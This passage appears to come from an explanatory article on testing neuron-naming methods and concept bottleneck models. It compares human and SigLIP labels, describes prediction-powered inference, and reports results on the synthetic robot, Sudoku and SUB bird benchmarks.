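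At $2.16 per name, testing every unit of a bird model with 112 concepts would cost about $242. This assumes that crowd workers judge beak shapes about as well as objects in ImageNet. They probably can't judge medical concepts as well, so the low price wouldn't apply there. The ratings also record only whether a concept is present, so they can't be used to test grounding.

### When the cheap model supplies the prior

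SigLIP can also provide the prior, with a separate guess for each picture. This reduces the number of human ratings needed, but SigLIP then influences the answer as well as the choice of pictures. In the table above, two "yes" votes give a probability of 15 per cent or 77 per cent depending on the prior, and no later step removes this difference.

The effect is large in the main study, which compared five methods of naming neurons on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The table shows the average correlations for the two methods that scored highest overall, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. The tested version of Linear Explanations chooses names using SigLIP's labels, and CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP.

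| Network and naming method | Flat 5% prior | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B-16, Linear Explanations | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| ViT-B-16, CLIP-Dissect | 0.093 | 0.157 |

Linear Explanations ranks first with either prior, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as a sign that the ranking is robust. But its lead on ViT-B-16 is only 0.008 with the flat prior, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.43), and grows to 0.088 when SigLIP supplies the prior. A SigLIP prior is not a neutral test of names that SigLIP helped to choose. If SigLIP confuses water with boats, its scores will favour "boat" as the name for a water unit and then push the labels for pictures of water towards "boat". Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but a newer model of the same family may make the same mistakes. The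 flat prior therefore gives a fairer comparison between these methods.

A fair comparison is expensive, however. When tested against ImageNet's own labels, SigLIP's predictions alone were about as accurate as a human study with a flat prior and 800 ratings per name. The main study used 540, so with a flat prior its human ratings were probably less accurate than the SigLIP predictions they were meant to check. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 ratings per name, SigLIP combined with human ratings for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings with a flat prior above that.

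These thresholds depend on the concepts. SigLIP detects most of the concepts in the validation data almost perfectly, as the table of 2,048 neurons shows. For attributes such as beak shape, where CLIP's labels produced a bird model with useless concept scores, human ratings should become more accurate than machine labels much sooner. An experimenter can check the machine labels by having people carefully label a few dozen pictures per concept and comparing the two sets of labels.

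### Correcting machine-made labels with a few human ones

Another way to combine the two kinds of label keeps the machine's mistakes from biasing the result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes this method, prediction-powered inference, which combines a small human-labelled sample with a machine's predictions for a larger one. Let Z be the human label for a picture and g the machine's label. Humans label L pictures, and the machine labels those and U others. The estimate of the average human label is

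(λ/U) Σ g + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg)

The first sum covers the U pictures that only the machine labelled, and the second covers the L pictures that both the machine and a human labelled. The number λ sets how much weight the machine's labels get. The two terms containing λg cancel on average, leaving the average of Z, however biased the machine is. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human labels.

Suppose a machine labels 48 per cent of 10,000 photographs as showing a red wing. On 200 other photographs, people give that label to 40 per cent and the machine to 46 per cent, so the machine's figure is 6 points too high. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 48 − 6 = 42 per cent. If the machine and the people disagree on 20 of the 200 photographs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 42 ± 4.4 points, compared with 40 ± 6.8 points for the 200 human labels alone. Without the machine, people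 would have to label about 470 photographs to get the narrower interval.

The saving arises because the differences Z − g vary less than the labels themselves, which may not be true for a rare concept. If 0.5 per cent of photographs show a curved beak and the machine mislabels 1 per cent of all photographs, the differences vary more than the labels, and λ = 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. If the machine's errors are spread evenly over the photographs, a λ of about one third works best and still narrows the interval somewhat. The human-labelled photographs must also be a random sample or be weighted as in importance sampling.

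Prediction-powered inference seems little used in interpretability so far, although nothing prevents its use. One can calculate a correlation from averages, such as the average label and the average of the label times the activation, and correct each average with this method. Unlike a SigLIP prior, the correction would let a machine's labels narrow the interval without determining its centre.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) provides a related guarantee for a different source of error, the random choice of pictures. It repeats the naming procedure on many random resamples of the data and collects the names that come up most often. If the right name is among the candidates and the similarity score distinguishes it from the others, this set contains the right name with a known minimum probability. The guarantee does not account for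 labels that are wrong in the same way every time.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

Generating the pictures with a program removes the need for raters, because the program also records what is in each picture. Skirzyński and colleagues built two benchmarks for CBMs this way.

One dataset contains 7,680 cartoon robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". The robots differ in nine body parts, such as the head, which is square or round, and their feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat. The experimenter chooses the formula that determines a robot's type from its parts, and can therefore change one thing at a time, for example by leaving a concept off the list or having a machine provide the labels.

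Skirzyński and colleagues trained CBMs with three versions of the concept labels. The complete list contains every concept in the formula. The incomplete list names only the six foot shapes that occur in the training pictures, as an annotator who had seen only those pictures might do. The third version uses the incomplete list with labels from CLIP. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after replacing all the concept scores it was unsure of with the true values.

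| Concept labels | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list, true labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Incomplete list, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete list, CLIP's labels | 71.9% | 53.6% |

An ordinary network reached 88 per cent accuracy, so correcting concepts is worthwhile only with the complete list. In the incomplete case, 40 per cent of the test robots have feet that match none of the listed shapes. Even with every concept corrected, the model classifies only 77 per cent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the others. Three more elaborate kinds of CBM, which can use extra information that bypasses the concepts, didn't beat the ordinary network either.

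With CLIP's labels, correcting the concepts makes the model much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's graded scores with its own yes-or-no answers. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though none of the answers changed. The classifier had been relying on information leaked through the exact values of the scores, and any correction destroys that information. The machine-labelled row uses a type of CBM designed for such labels, so part of the difference before correction may be due to the model. However, accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in two of the other three kinds of CBM. The third, a concept embedding model, was unaffected because it was rarely unsure enough to need correction.

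Another experiment shows why a labeller's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A simulated expert and a language model each corrected concepts, and both were right about 80 per cent of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, but the language model's achieved only 11 per cent. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across concepts, while the language model's were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. On that concept, the language model did no better than guessing. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the results swapped too. With real photographs, they would have had to label everything to trace the difference to a single concept.

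In the other benchmark, models check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, each of which is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true, so small errors accumulate. If errors are independent, an error rate of 1.1 per cent per concept puts at least one mistake in a quarter of the boards, and a rate of 2.5 per cent puts one in half of them. When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, each detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with a mistake rose from a quarter to more than half. At a required accuracy of 99 per cent, the share of boards that a standard CBM could decide without help fell from 80 to 59 per cent. A concept accuracy of 98 per cent seems excellent for classifying birds, but it may be inadequate for a decision that depends on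 many concepts at once.

### Birds with one attribute changed

Models trained on CUB need to be tested on pictures of birds. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 realistic generated images, each showing a known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that detects crown colour should predict yellow, while one that recognises the blue jay and infers its usual attributes should predict blue.

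An image generator has the same weakness as the models under test. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Bader and colleagues generate two pictures from the same noise, one of the altered jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they average the two noise predictions wherever these are similar, which makes the jay more likely to get a yellow crown. They gradually phase out the averaging so that the pictures develop separately, and discard the picture of the second bird.

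Labelling generated pictures takes some human work, but not much. Bader and colleagues kept the 33 of the 200 CUB species that a classifier always recognised in the generator's pictures. They also dropped attributes that a vision-language model, InternVL, couldn't identify reliably in real photographs. For each remaining combination of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 for which InternVL's confidence in the new attribute was highest. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute, fewer than 2,000 in all, and the researchers removed attributes that failed. In a separate test, people identified the inserted attribute 94 per cent of the time.

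The next table shows how often various models reported the inserted attribute, which is present, and the removed one, which is absent. The CBMs in the first two rows learned from species-level labels and match them on 97 per cent of ordinary CUB test pairs.

| Model | Reports inserted attribute | Reports removed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, concepts and species trained separately | 41% | 48% |
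| CBM, trained together | 34% | 46% |
| CBM, trained together on per-image labels | 27% | 33% |
| CBM, a separate network per concept | 0.4% | 0% |
| Concept embedding model | 46% | 13% |
| People | 94% | 3% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detects the inserted attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that rarely predicts any attribute will score below 50 per cent even if it responds to the right things. The model with a separate network per concept almost never predicts that a concept is present, which explains both of its extreme figures.

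Comparing the two columns is more informative. A model that uses the relevant part of the image should predict the inserted attribute far more often than the removed one. The first three CBMs do the opposite. Small differences mean little because the two columns cover partly different attributes, but all six models that Alshami and colleagues tested on the same synthetic birds also predicted the removed attribute more often. This is roughly what we would expect if species recognition strongly influences the concept scores. The models don't simply look up attributes by species, because then they would predict the removed attribute nearly every time.

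The concept embedding model looks like an exception in Bader and colleagues' results, where it reported the inserted attribute in 46 per cent of cases and the removed one in 13 per cent. In Alshami and colleagues' results, the same kind of model reported the inserted attribute in 33 per cent of cases and the removed one in 48 per cent. The two models were evidently trained differently, since the second matched 96 per cent of the ordinary CUB labels and the first 81 per cent, yet the second did worse on SUB.

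Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models of the kind that researchers use as labellers, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. Each model had to choose one attribute from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". The models picked the inserted attribute 39 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent expected from guessing and 92 per cent for people. They picked the removed attribute 18 to 27 per cent of the time, two to three times as often as chance. This is a systematic error, which a concept model can learn from the labels.

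### What generated pictures leave out

SUB has reliable labels for only two attributes per picture, the one inserted and the one removed. The generator may have changed others too. People checked that the bird hadn't changed too much overall, but nobody recorded all 112 concepts. Researchers therefore can't use SUB to test whether a unit for "curved beak" also responds to yellow crowns, or to calculate leakage, which needs every concept label. Drawings made by a program, such as the robots or the Elements pictures, have complete labels but look nothing like photographs.

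A model may also fail on SUB because generated birds differ subtly from photographed ones. The choice of species partly guards against this, since a classifier trained on real birds recognised all the generated pictures of the 33 species it was tested on. A stronger control would measure the CBMs' concept accuracy on unaltered birds from the same generator. If accuracy stayed near 97 per cent on those birds and fell sharply only after the substitution, that would indicate that the substitution caused the failure.

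The filtering probably makes SUB easier than the real task, because it excludes species that the generator draws badly, attributes that InternVL can't recognise and pictures in which the change isn't obvious. Poor results on SUB are therefore more convincing than good ones. In medicine, a generator may draw a rare lesion wrongly and only a specialist could tell, so most of the work again falls to the specialist.

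Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracies on their benchmarks may overestimate performance on real data. They expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. The Sudoku result, for example, should apply to checking forms, where a document is valid only if every required section is complete. But a model has to be trained on the robots to be tested on them, so checking whether a particular skin-lesion model has a mislabelled unit requires someone to look at pictures of skin.
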